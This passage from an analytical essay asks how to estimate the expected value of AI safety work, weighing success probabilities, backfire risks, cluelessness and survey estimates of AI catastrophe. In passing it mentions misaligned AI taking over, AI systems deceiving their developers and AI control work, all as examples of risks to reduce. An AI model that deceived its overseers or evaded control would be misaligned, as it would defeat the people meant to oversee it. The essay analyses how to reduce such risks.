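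Choosing flourishing as the goal changes both p and V. Suppose two efforts each improve the odds of their aim by 1 in 1,000. The first lowers the risk of extinction. Its V is the difference in value between an average future in which humanity survives and extinction, which is 20% of the value of the best future, so its expected value is 0.02% of the best. The second turns a mediocre future, worth 10% of the best, into the best one, but only if humanity survives. Its p is 0.9 in 1,000 because there is a 10% chance of extinction. But its V is 90% of the best, so its expected value is about 0.08%, four times that of the first.

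AI might affect flourishing through the values developers give powerful systems, how people divide power over those systems, or how digital minds are treated if their lives matter morally. For these reasons, an effort to shape AI could have great value even if the chance of an AI takeover is small.

However, it is harder to argue that an improvement in flourishing will last. Extinction lasts without anyone's help, but a society can change its laws for better or worse. Tarsney expects the rate of cancelling events to be higher for changes in institutions and values than for survival, because people can more easily undo such changes or make them later anyway. Suppose an effort to improve flourishing is worth four times as much as an effort to prevent extinction if both effects last equally long. In Tarsney's cubic model, doubling the cancelling rate for the flourishing effort divides its value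 by 16, so the extinction effort becomes worth four times as much. If humanity remains on Earth, the doubling only halves the flourishing effort's value, so it is still worth twice as much as the extinction effort.

The value of survival also depends on whether civilisation flourishes. Tarsney considers the possibility that civilisation lasts but moves between good and terrible conditions. If these balanced out, preserving civilisation would have an expected value close to zero, even with a high p and a very low r. He thinks an exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence. But V could still be much smaller than an estimate based only on the number of future lives, and if the terrible conditions outweighed the good ones, V would be negative.

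## The view that the main doubt is whether the effort helps or harms

An effort to shape AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also cause one that would not otherwise have happened. Let h be the probability that the outcome is good with the effort and would have been bad without it. Let d be the probability that the outcome is bad with the effort and would have been good without it. Cases in which the effort changes nothing drop out, so

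**p = h − d.**

Suppose a research programme has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one. Then the net probability p is 1%, and if 8 billion lives are at stake, the programme saves 80 million of them in expectation. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is 4% instead, p is −1%, and the programme loses 80 million lives in expectation. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the expected gain or loss is a trillion lives. Larger stakes therefore increase the expected harm from a harmful programme as much as the expected benefit from a useful one.

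The difference between h and d is also harder to estimate than either of them. An error of a factor of two is small in this subject. But if the true values could be anywhere from half to twice the estimates of 3% and 2%, then p could be anything from −2.5% to 5%, so even its sign would be unknown.

A low baseline risk leaves more room for harm, because d cannot exceed the chance that things would have gone well, just as h cannot exceed the baseline risk. If the baseline risk is 5%, even a perfect effort gains only 5 percentage points, while a disastrous one could lose 95. These limits don't show that harm is likely. But someone who expects AI to turn out well by default has more reason to be wary of interfering than someone who expects disaster.

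### How an effort can backfire

Safety research can speed up AI development, because a system that does what people ask is easier to sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success in 2022 drew a lot of money into the industry. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped bring strong AI closer and so left less time to make it safe. Defenders answer that companies would soon have found a similar method, and that today's systems would be harder to control without it. Both sides could have their facts right, in which case they disagree about how much time was lost and how much it was worth.

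Efforts to shape advanced AI can also intensify the race to build it. A government that tries to build strong AI first, so that a careful country leads, may prompt its rivals to start their own programmes. Even a warning can have this effect, because an official who hears that AI could give one country power over all the others has reason to hurry as well as to be cautious.

Measures to prevent racing often concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford a licence, or governments merge all the work into one project, precautions are easier to enforce but fewer people control the technology. Suppose a merger lowered the risk of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points, as intended, but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 3. If both outcomes count as catastrophes, the merger's p is −1%.

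False assurance is different because even a sound safety test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose one in ten new AI systems is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones. If the developer would have released every system anyway, the test cuts the share of systems that are dangerous and get released from 10% to 2%. But if the developer would have released nothing without a test, the test raises that share from zero to 2%.

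### Companies founded for the sake of safety

All these concerns come up in the argument over AI companies whose founders wanted to make AI safer. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk has said he feared Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control the technology alone. In 2021, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.

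Anthropic's founders reasoned that other companies would build powerful AI whether or not they did, so it was better to have careful people among the leaders. They also argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable systems, which cost too much for most universities and charities to train. And they hoped a leading company could influence its competitors' practices and governments' rules.

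Critics charge that these companies accelerated the race that their founders feared. Each one brought in more investors and talented engineers, and had to keep releasing better products to pay for its research. After ChatGPT's success, Google hurried to release a rival. Critics add that a reputation for safety can reassure politicians and attract idealistic staff to work that makes AI more powerful. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. That delay is some evidence of restraint, though it also shows that a competitor's release can remove the reason for waiting.

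The earlier example of five companies, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a sixth company has only a 5% chance.

| Effect of founding the sixth company | Chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The company is never founded | 41% |
| It joins the other five and does not affect them | 44% |
| It takes the place of one of the five | 38% |
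| Its example lowers the others' risk from 10% to 8% each | 37% |
| Its competition raises the others' risk from 10% to 12% each | 50% |

A sixth company that is safer than its competitors but changes nothing else still adds to the total risk. To make up for its own 5%, it would have to lower each competitor's risk from 10% to about 9.1%. The founders' case therefore depends mainly on the claim that they displace or improve other companies. If powerful AI was coming anyway, that reduces the harm they could have done by speeding it up, but it doesn't show that they did any good. Founders also stand to gain money and prestige, which is a reason to want other people's estimates of h and d as well as theirs.

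OpenAI's founding also shows that avoiding one kind of harm can cause another. Starting a competitor was a sensible response if the danger was one company controlling AI, but more competitors meant a faster race. Judging the decision requires comparing these two dangers, whose sizes are unknown.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Some doubts about whether an action does good apply to every action. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home and delays other people too. If one of those people conceives a child that day, a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child is conceived, and that child's whole life becomes an effect of the decision to help. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats a priest's story that a boy rescued the young Adolf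 Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves shows that the good and bad effects probably do not balance out over time. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the size of the total is usually closer to 100 than to zero. So nobody can know that stopping for the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

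In expectation, however, the unknown effects cancel. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but walking past her might do so too. The two possibilities should have the same probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness and thinks people can still act on the effects they can foresee.

The philosopher James Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted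 principle fails, since one half is clearly the right probability of heads for a coin you know nothing about. The statistics of medical trials also rely on such assumptions.

Greaves considers a second situation, complex cluelessness, more troubling. It arises when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is bed nets, which save children and so may increase the population, although parents may also have fewer children when more survive. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign charities that provide health care might also make citizens less likely to demand it from their governments. These arguments involve different causes and rest on different evidence, so there is no reason to assume that they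 cancel out.

AI work has the same structure, since there is an argument that safety research makes AI easier to sell but no matching argument that neglecting the research does. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction doesn't hold and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the cancelling argument may fail for trivial actions too.

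Greaves also questions how serious complex cluelessness is. People face competing reasons with no obvious way to weigh them when they choose a degree or a job, or decide whether to have children, and governments face them when they decide whether to go to war. Most people make such choices without being paralysed. Perhaps donors should do the same, or perhaps their discomfort has some other explanation.

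### When a range replaces a single probability

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) summarises the ordinary response to complex cluelessness as estimating the total value anyway and choosing the option with the highest expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and accepts that it may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive, because he thinks the evidence is often too poor to support any exact probability.

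The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities. A person then has a set of probability functions instead of just one, and each function gives exact probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose these functions put the net p of a $1 billion AI effort anywhere from −1% to 3%. With 8 billion lives at stake, the effort's expected value ranges from 80 million lives lost to 240 million saved. Spending the money on bed nets would save 250,000 lives, ignoring indirect effects. The AI effort therefore has a higher expected value than the nets under some functions in the set but not others.

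Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected value. Neither option in this example is better, so a donor may choose either. The two options are not exactly equal, though. If they were, the nets would become the better option if they saved 1,000 more lives. They do not, because some functions would still give the AI effort an expected value millions of lives higher.

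Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between donating to nets and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. He cites an estimate that nets can save a young child's life for around $4,500, less than the cost of one wish. But either donation could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and even a minute change in that risk could outweigh the child's life. If the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough, the rule permits someone who wants only to do the most good to give to Make-A-Wish.

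He expects similar trouble for efforts aimed at the far future, including those that spread awareness of the dangers of AI, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their aims. He admits that he cannot prove the range must be so wide and that his argument relies on intuition. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

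The maximality rule has odd results of its own. Mogensen describes two bets, offered one right after the other, on whether some statement is true. The first pays $15 if the statement is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the probability that the statement is true ranges from 10% to 90%, each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range. The rule therefore permits someone to refuse both bets and give up a guaranteed $5.

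Another rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the AI example, this means choosing the nets, because the worst estimate for the AI effort is a loss of 80 million lives. Mogensen objects that rationality cannot require people to act as though the worst estimate were correct. Under this rule, adding one very pessimistic function to the set could rule out an effort whose expected value is much higher than the alternative's under every other function.

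Greaves and MacAskill do not say whether rational people may or must have imprecise probabilities. They reject 0.001 lives per $100 as a single estimate for AI work. They also think, with less confidence, that no reasonable set of probability functions includes one that gives a figure that low. If they are right, the whole range for AI work lies above the value of nets, and the maximality rule favours AI. The dispute is then whether a reasonable range for p extends below zero.

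### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a writer on decision-making under deep uncertainty, replies in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that Greaves and MacAskill's claim greatly understates how easily efforts can backfire. His main reason is unawareness, meaning that people have never thought of many of the outcomes that matter and can describe others only vaguely, such as "misaligned AI takes over".

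DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, you need grounds to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is vague enough, you have no such grounds, and neither action is better than the other or equal to it.
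3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that vague.

Concern for the good of everyone, everywhere and at all times, therefore never justifies choosing one action over another. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

His example is work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. He supposes that it could change the probability that AIs disempower humanity and then settle space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The work might reduce the danger as intended, but it might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from more useful work. He also doubts that space settlement by humans would clearly be better than settlement by AIs, since each covers many different futures. The signs of both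 p and V in the formula EV = p × V are then in doubt.

DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, because the evidence does not justify narrower ranges. But he chose the ranges to include zero, so they cannot show that a reasonable person's range must include it. Whether it must depends on how plausible the backfire stories are, which varies from one effort to another. A study that might help developers build stronger systems could more obviously do harm than a confidential check for a known fault.

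Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar worry about people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without suspecting how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a calculation can include a catch-all state, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Later discoveries may change the estimate, as any new information can, but a decision can still be rational given what people know when they make it. And since their case needs only a lower bound, it holds even if nobody has thought of the best option.

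The catch-all state makes it possible to write down a complete calculation, but DiGiovanni objects that nobody knows what value or probability to give that state. New discoveries undermine the assumption that its effects are the same whichever action one takes. For example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might realise that the campaign could help a hostile AI win people's sympathy. They should probably become more suspicious of the effects they have not yet discovered, but it is hard to say by how much. The possibilities people think of may also be a biased sample, because someone eager to act notices reasons for acting.

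Greaves and MacAskill also reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. This is a reasonable starting point, since people who aim at a result are usually more likely to produce it than its opposite. However, the size of each effect matters as well as its probability. If an effort has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2, it succeeds more often than it fails but raises the risk by 0.02 points on average. An effort can also achieve its aim but do greater harm elsewhere, as in the example of the merger that prevents a takeover but makes dictatorship more likely.

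DiGiovanni attributes a related reply to Lewis, that intuitions slightly better than chance would be enough to favour one action. DiGiovanni answers that no direct evidence shows that people's intuitions about total consequences are even that good. Forecasters have done well on questions about the near future, but he doubts that this record applies to superintelligence or space settlement.

Other critics think DiGiovanni's argument proves too much. One objection, which he attributes to Richard Ngo, is that people are also unaware of many possibilities in everyday decisions, yet are presumably not clueless about those decisions. He replies that a choice becomes impossible to judge when the result depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in missing details. This criterion is workable, but people will disagree about when an AI project meets it.

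*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the first premise concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that one can infer this indirectly. For instance, a patient who doesn't know how a treatment works can still have good reason to expect that doctors would recommend it. Comparable reasons are hard to find for efforts to shape AI, because no expert has seen how such efforts turn out in the long run.

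What a donor should do can depend on why they reject DiGiovanni's conclusion. He notes that a donor who thinks it is legitimate to ignore effects they cannot assess should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. A donor who thinks people should always form a best guess must instead consider as many remote effects as possible. AI work might still be the better choice on that approach, but the donor would first have to try to estimate its harms.

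His argument is weaker for someone who cares only about people now alive. That person can ignore distant space settlements and has to judge only whether an effort makes those people more likely to survive and live well. Racing, false assurance and concentration of power could still make p negative. But those harms would appear within decades, and people can look for early signs, such as a company releasing a system it would otherwise have held back.

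## How success probabilities are estimated and how much they move the result

Nobody can observe the probability of success, p, so people estimate it from other numbers. Most start with the baseline risk and multiply it by guesses about what a project would change. Others start with how much risk the whole field could remove and assign part of that reduction to one worker or grant. Researchers could also ask experts for p directly, but nearly all surveys cover only the baseline risk.

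### Current estimates of the baseline risk

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because AI Impacts invited people who had published in six academic venues, and those companies now publish less there.

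Other groups gave very different answers.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same forecasting tournament, 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
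| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | 10% |
| 59 leaders of work on existential risk, early 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | about 50% |

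Some of the differences come from the questions. The mid-2026 figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which counts deaths, so a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would qualify even if the survivors recovered, but a takeover that killed few people would not. Wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 survey, the median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for automating every occupation it was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in an earlier survey.

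Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the Harvard audience's high figure partly to its members having chosen to attend. Most leaders of work on existential risk had presumably decided that the danger was serious before anyone surveyed them. AI researchers may have the opposite bias, since people optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it.

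Language models' estimates vary less than people's, but this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question that researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, so treating them as 241 additional opinions would count the human surveys twice.

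Estimates also rest on different assumptions about how people will respond to the danger. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That figure is a baseline for judging how much regulation would help. An ordinary survey answer may already allow for new rules, so using it as the baseline could make a law look less useful than it is.

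*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring p. It had 272 experts judge 24 risks from AI, both under current trends and with practical measures to reduce them. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under current trends, but only five with the measures. These counts don't show how large p is, because a fall from 11% to 9% counts the same as a fall from 40% to 1%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap.

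### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a team wants to build a test that detects when an AI system is deceiving its developers. It might estimate p from these guesses:

- The baseline risk is 10%.
- Half of that risk comes from deception that such a test could detect.
- There is a 2% chance that the team produces a working test in time and that nobody else would have done so.
- If it does, there is a 30% chance that the companies that matter adopt the test.
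- If they adopt it, there is a 20% chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

**p = 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.**

Only the first number is based on a survey. Replacing it with the superforecasters' 0.38% makes p 1 in 440,000, while using the 25% from leaders in the field makes it 1 in 6,700, so the choice of survey can change p by a factor of 66. But if each of the last three guesses could be three times too high or too low, the highest and lowest possible values of p would differ by a factor of 729. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and a typical error in p would be a factor of about seven in either direction.

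Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If companies adopt only tests that work, the overall chance of adoption is 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. Multiplying the 2% by this 0.6% would count the difficulty of building the test twice and make p fifty times too low.

The number of steps also matters, because a moderate difference in optimism about each step compounds. Six steps with an 80% chance each give a 26% chance of overall success, while six with a 50% chance each give 1.6%, a seventeenfold difference. A chain also describes only one route to success. The team might fail to build the test but train someone who later solves another problem, and a complete estimate would add the probability of that route.

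### What a higher baseline risk changes

Doubling the baseline risk doubles p only if the effort removes the same share of the risk in both cases. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which it doesn't. In its model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator moves some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, which reduces the services customers receive during the dangerous period by 11.5%. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the baseline is higher. The baseline is three times as high in the second case, but p rises only from 11 to 24 percentage points.

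The safety research roughly halves the cumulative hazard in both cases. (The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).) But when the danger is very high, people who escape one catastrophe are more likely to suffer another before the period ends.

If the danger never ends, the baseline risk can drop out of the calculation altogether. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, starts from a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A civilisation that survives the present century's danger can then expect value of v/r, counting that century. If an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk, its value is

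**(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.**

Removing 1% of the risk is therefore worth a hundredth of a century whether the baseline risk r is 2% or 20%, so a better survey of r wouldn't help someone who accepts this model. Muñoz Morán warns that simple rules like this hold in only a few scenarios, and this one fails if the danger soon passes.

An estimate of the share of risk removed must also cover the same period as the baseline risk. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the yearly risk is about 0.22%, or 20% over a century, and an effort halves it for five years. A law that a later government repeals might have this effect. The century's risk then falls by only about 0.45 percentage points, whereas multiplying the 20% by one half would give a reduction of 10 points.

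### Dividing up what the field could achieve

Another method avoids tracing the steps of a particular project. A simple model from 2023 measures careers in microdooms, each of which is a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. It assumes that AI safety has 350 workers, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, n, so every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk:

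**reduction = 0.20 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)**

Since ln(100,000) is about 11.5, the next worker adds roughly 0.20 ÷ (11.5 × n). With 350 workers, that is just over 49 in a million. With the 1,100 workers estimated for 2025, it falls to 16 in a million, and if the true number is already 2,200, it is 8 in a million.

Sixteen microdooms would still save about 126,000 lives in expectation, if success saves everyone now alive. If a career costs $5 million ($200,000 a year for 25 years), the same money spent on bed nets would save 1,250 lives, about a hundredth as many. The career's advantage depends on the assumption that 100,000 workers could lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and the model includes no evidence for it. If they could lower it by only 0.2 points, the career and the nets would do about the same amount of good.

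The logarithm also gives absurd results for a small field. By this formula, the second person ever to work on AI safety lowered the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the first 350 people together lowered it by more than 10. At best, the formula describes a field that is already fairly large. If the relationship is instead linear, and raising the number of workers from 350 to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points, each added worker lowers it by about 10 microdooms.

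In a third version of the model, the 350 workers together reduce risk by 10 percentage points, but a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The average contribution is 286 microdooms, while the median is 31. If 1,100 workers shared the same 10 points, the average would be 91 and the median about 10. The average therefore greatly overstates the likely contribution of an applicant who does not expect to be exceptional. Even the median may overstate what would be lost if a worker left, because a replacement might do much of the same work.

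Tarsney's estimate is an extreme case of the same method because it assigns $1 million of research an equal share of what all human labour could achieve in a thousand years.

### Replacement, failure and harm

A calculator that a university student published in 2026 discounts a researcher's impact for work that someone else would have done anyway. It is meant for a new graduate who works in AI safety for 3.6 years before strong AI arrives. The student assumed a 0.75% risk of an AI catastrophe and that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of that risk. Because junior researchers produce less, the graduate adds only 1.7 years of average-quality work to a total of about 15,000 years, which is 0.000164 of a doubling. The student then kept 30% of the result, assuming that someone else would have supplied the rest.

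**p = 0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.000164 × 0.30 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 54 million.**

The student counted about 90 billion people, including future generations, and concluded that the short career was worth $13.6 million in donations to the charities GiveWell recommends. This figure is somewhat higher than the one calculated from the listed inputs. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the career saves about 150 lives in expectation.

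The 0.75% was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises p to 1 in 1.6 million. The student now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other numbers in it are probably wrong. The 5% per doubling comes from the low end of a range that someone suggested in an online discussion, and no measurement supports it.

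One reader objected that the calculator left out the possibility that safety research does harm. Rethink Priorities includes this possibility in its cross-cause model, which compares spending on AI, health and other problems. The default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

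Suppose a good effect would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 and a bad effect would raise it by the same amount. Then p is about 1.4 in a million, or 2.5 in a million if the harm is ignored. Raising the chance of no effect from 96.4% to 98.2% halves p, but lowering the chance that an effect is good from 70% to 50% reduces p to zero. At the default settings, p is also zero if the average harm is two and a third times as large as the average benefit. A donor to such a project should probably worry less about the high chance of failure than about whether its effects would be good.

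### How productive is safety research?

Every method so far requires a figure for how much protection a given amount of safety work produces. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured this and asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival might otherwise catch up.

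In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system's risk would be 57 times the ceiling without protection, so safety research must halve that risk about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety, for a total of 17.2 months. Since 30 months are available, keeping both promises looks possible, but only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the halvings take more than 34 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

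If safety research is productive enough, p can be very large. One policy in the model lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but gives up all customer services in the first two years and 13% of their value over five. This p of 67 percentage points applies to a regulator with control over a leading company, not to a donor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed the 75% starting risk as an illustrative figure, and the assumed productivity of safety research is fitted to that group's judgements.

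### Why p per dollar falls as spending grows

The logarithm in the microdooms model reflects a more general argument about diminishing returns. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will cost $1 million or $1 billion to solve. It may then be reasonable to give each doubling of total spending the same chance of solving it. Doubling spending from $100 million costs another $100 million, but doubling it from $10 billion costs another $10 billion. On this assumption, the increase in p from one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

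Greaves and Tarsney use this rule to ask how much of the world's income should go to reducing existential risk. They consider the case for the rule far from conclusive but know of no rule with a better defense. Suppose the world spends 0.001% of its income on the problem, or about $1 billion a year, and an extra dollar spent on it does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year. Under the rule, raising spending tenfold, to 0.01%, would remove this advantage.

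The best level of spending is higher than that, because the alternative use of the money also has diminishing returns. If people shared the world's income equally, each would have about 25 times $500, so an extra dollar of consumption would be worth about 1/25 as much. This justifies another 25-fold increase in spending on risk, to about 0.25% of world income. If the initial advantage were 10,000 to one instead of ten to one, the same reasoning would put the best level at about 71% of world income.

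Greaves and Tarsney believe that longtermists' estimates of the advantage of spending on the far future range from 10 times or less to 10,000 times or more. An estimate at the low end supports only what they call minimal longtermism. Expansive longtermism would still favour the far future after society had redirected much of its income to it. A high probability of success for the next dollar is therefore enough for a donor today, but a government planning to spend hundreds of billions also needs to know how fast that probability falls as spending grows.

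### The estimates on one scale

The next table converts several estimates to the p that $1 million buys. For the microdooms model and the student's calculator, it again assumes that a researcher costs $200,000 a year. The "funding threshold" is the minimum that a project to reduce existential risk should achieve, taken as the median of several figures one writer collected. The last column assumes that success saves the 8 billion people now alive.

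| Estimate | p per $1 million | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Microdooms model, with 1,100 workers | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 25,000 |
| Student's calculator, with a 25% baseline risk | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,800 |
| Funding threshold | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,700 |
| **Break-even with bed nets** | **3 × 10⁻⁸** | **250** |
| Student's calculator, with a 0.75% baseline risk | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10⁻⁸ | 80 |
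| Shulman and Thornley's measures, at their lowest estimate | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 |
| Jones's baseline, for the first $10 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9 |
| Tarsney | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0002 |

The highest figure is about 160 million times the lowest. This ratio overstates the disagreement, because the figures from Tarsney and from Greaves and MacAskill are deliberate lower bounds. Shulman and Thornley's figure is an average over $400 billion of spending on several dangers, so it is weak evidence of what the best AI project could achieve with its first $1 million.

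Without Tarsney's estimate, the highest estimate is still about 30,000 times the lowest, and the break-even probability lies between them. If only people now alive count, the choice of method can therefore decide whether AI work or bed nets looks better. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, the break-even probability falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹², and every estimate except Tarsney's is above it. If 10¹⁸ lives are at stake, every estimate is above break-even, including Tarsney's.

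### How much uncertainty about p moves the result

Since EV = p × V, the logarithm of EV is the sum of the logarithms of p and V. If the errors in p and V are independent, their variances on the logarithmic scale add too. Suppose someone's uncertainty about p has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, and their uncertainty about V has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude because they include every future generation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so p contributes 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, of the total variance.

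Suppose instead that they count only people alive today and are uncertain about V by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. If their uncertainty about p stays the same, p's share rises to 4/(4 + 0.09), or 98%.

The spread does not show which p to use. Suppose a donor considering a $1 million grant gives 10% credence to a model in which p is 10⁻⁴ and 90% to one in which it is 10⁻⁹. The average is

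**0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁵.**

Almost all of this comes from the optimistic model. The donor thinks the grant is most likely about thirty times worse than bed nets, yet the average p is more than 300 times the break-even point. Replacing the pessimistic 10⁻⁹ with zero would hardly change the average, while halving the credence in the optimistic model would halve it. Nets would have the higher expected value only if that credence fell below about 1 in 3,300. Further evidence for the pessimistic model is therefore useful only if it makes the optimistic one much less credible. Karnofsky's argument for shrinking rough estimates applies especially strongly here, because nearly the whole result comes from one favourable guess.

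The same point applies to surveys. Someone who gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the 25% from leaders in the field should use the ordinary average, about 13%, as their baseline risk. The geometric mean, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is only 3%, which understates that person's expected probability.

Averaging p and V separately is safe only if they are independent. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI remains a technology that governments can regulate and the future is fairly small, so p is 10⁻⁴ and V is 10¹⁰ lives. In the other, superintelligence arrives quickly and makes space settlement possible, but hardly anyone can influence it, so p is 10⁻⁸ and V is 10¹⁶ lives. The effort is worth a million lives in the first world and 100 million in the second, so its expected value is 50.5 million lives.

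Multiplying the average p, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, by the average V, about 5 × 10¹⁵, gives 250 billion lives, about 5,000 times too many. The mistake comes from combining the influence available in the small world with the population of the large one. If the larger p belonged to the larger future instead, multiplying the averages would give about half the correct answer.

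## What the record shows about attempts to influence AI development

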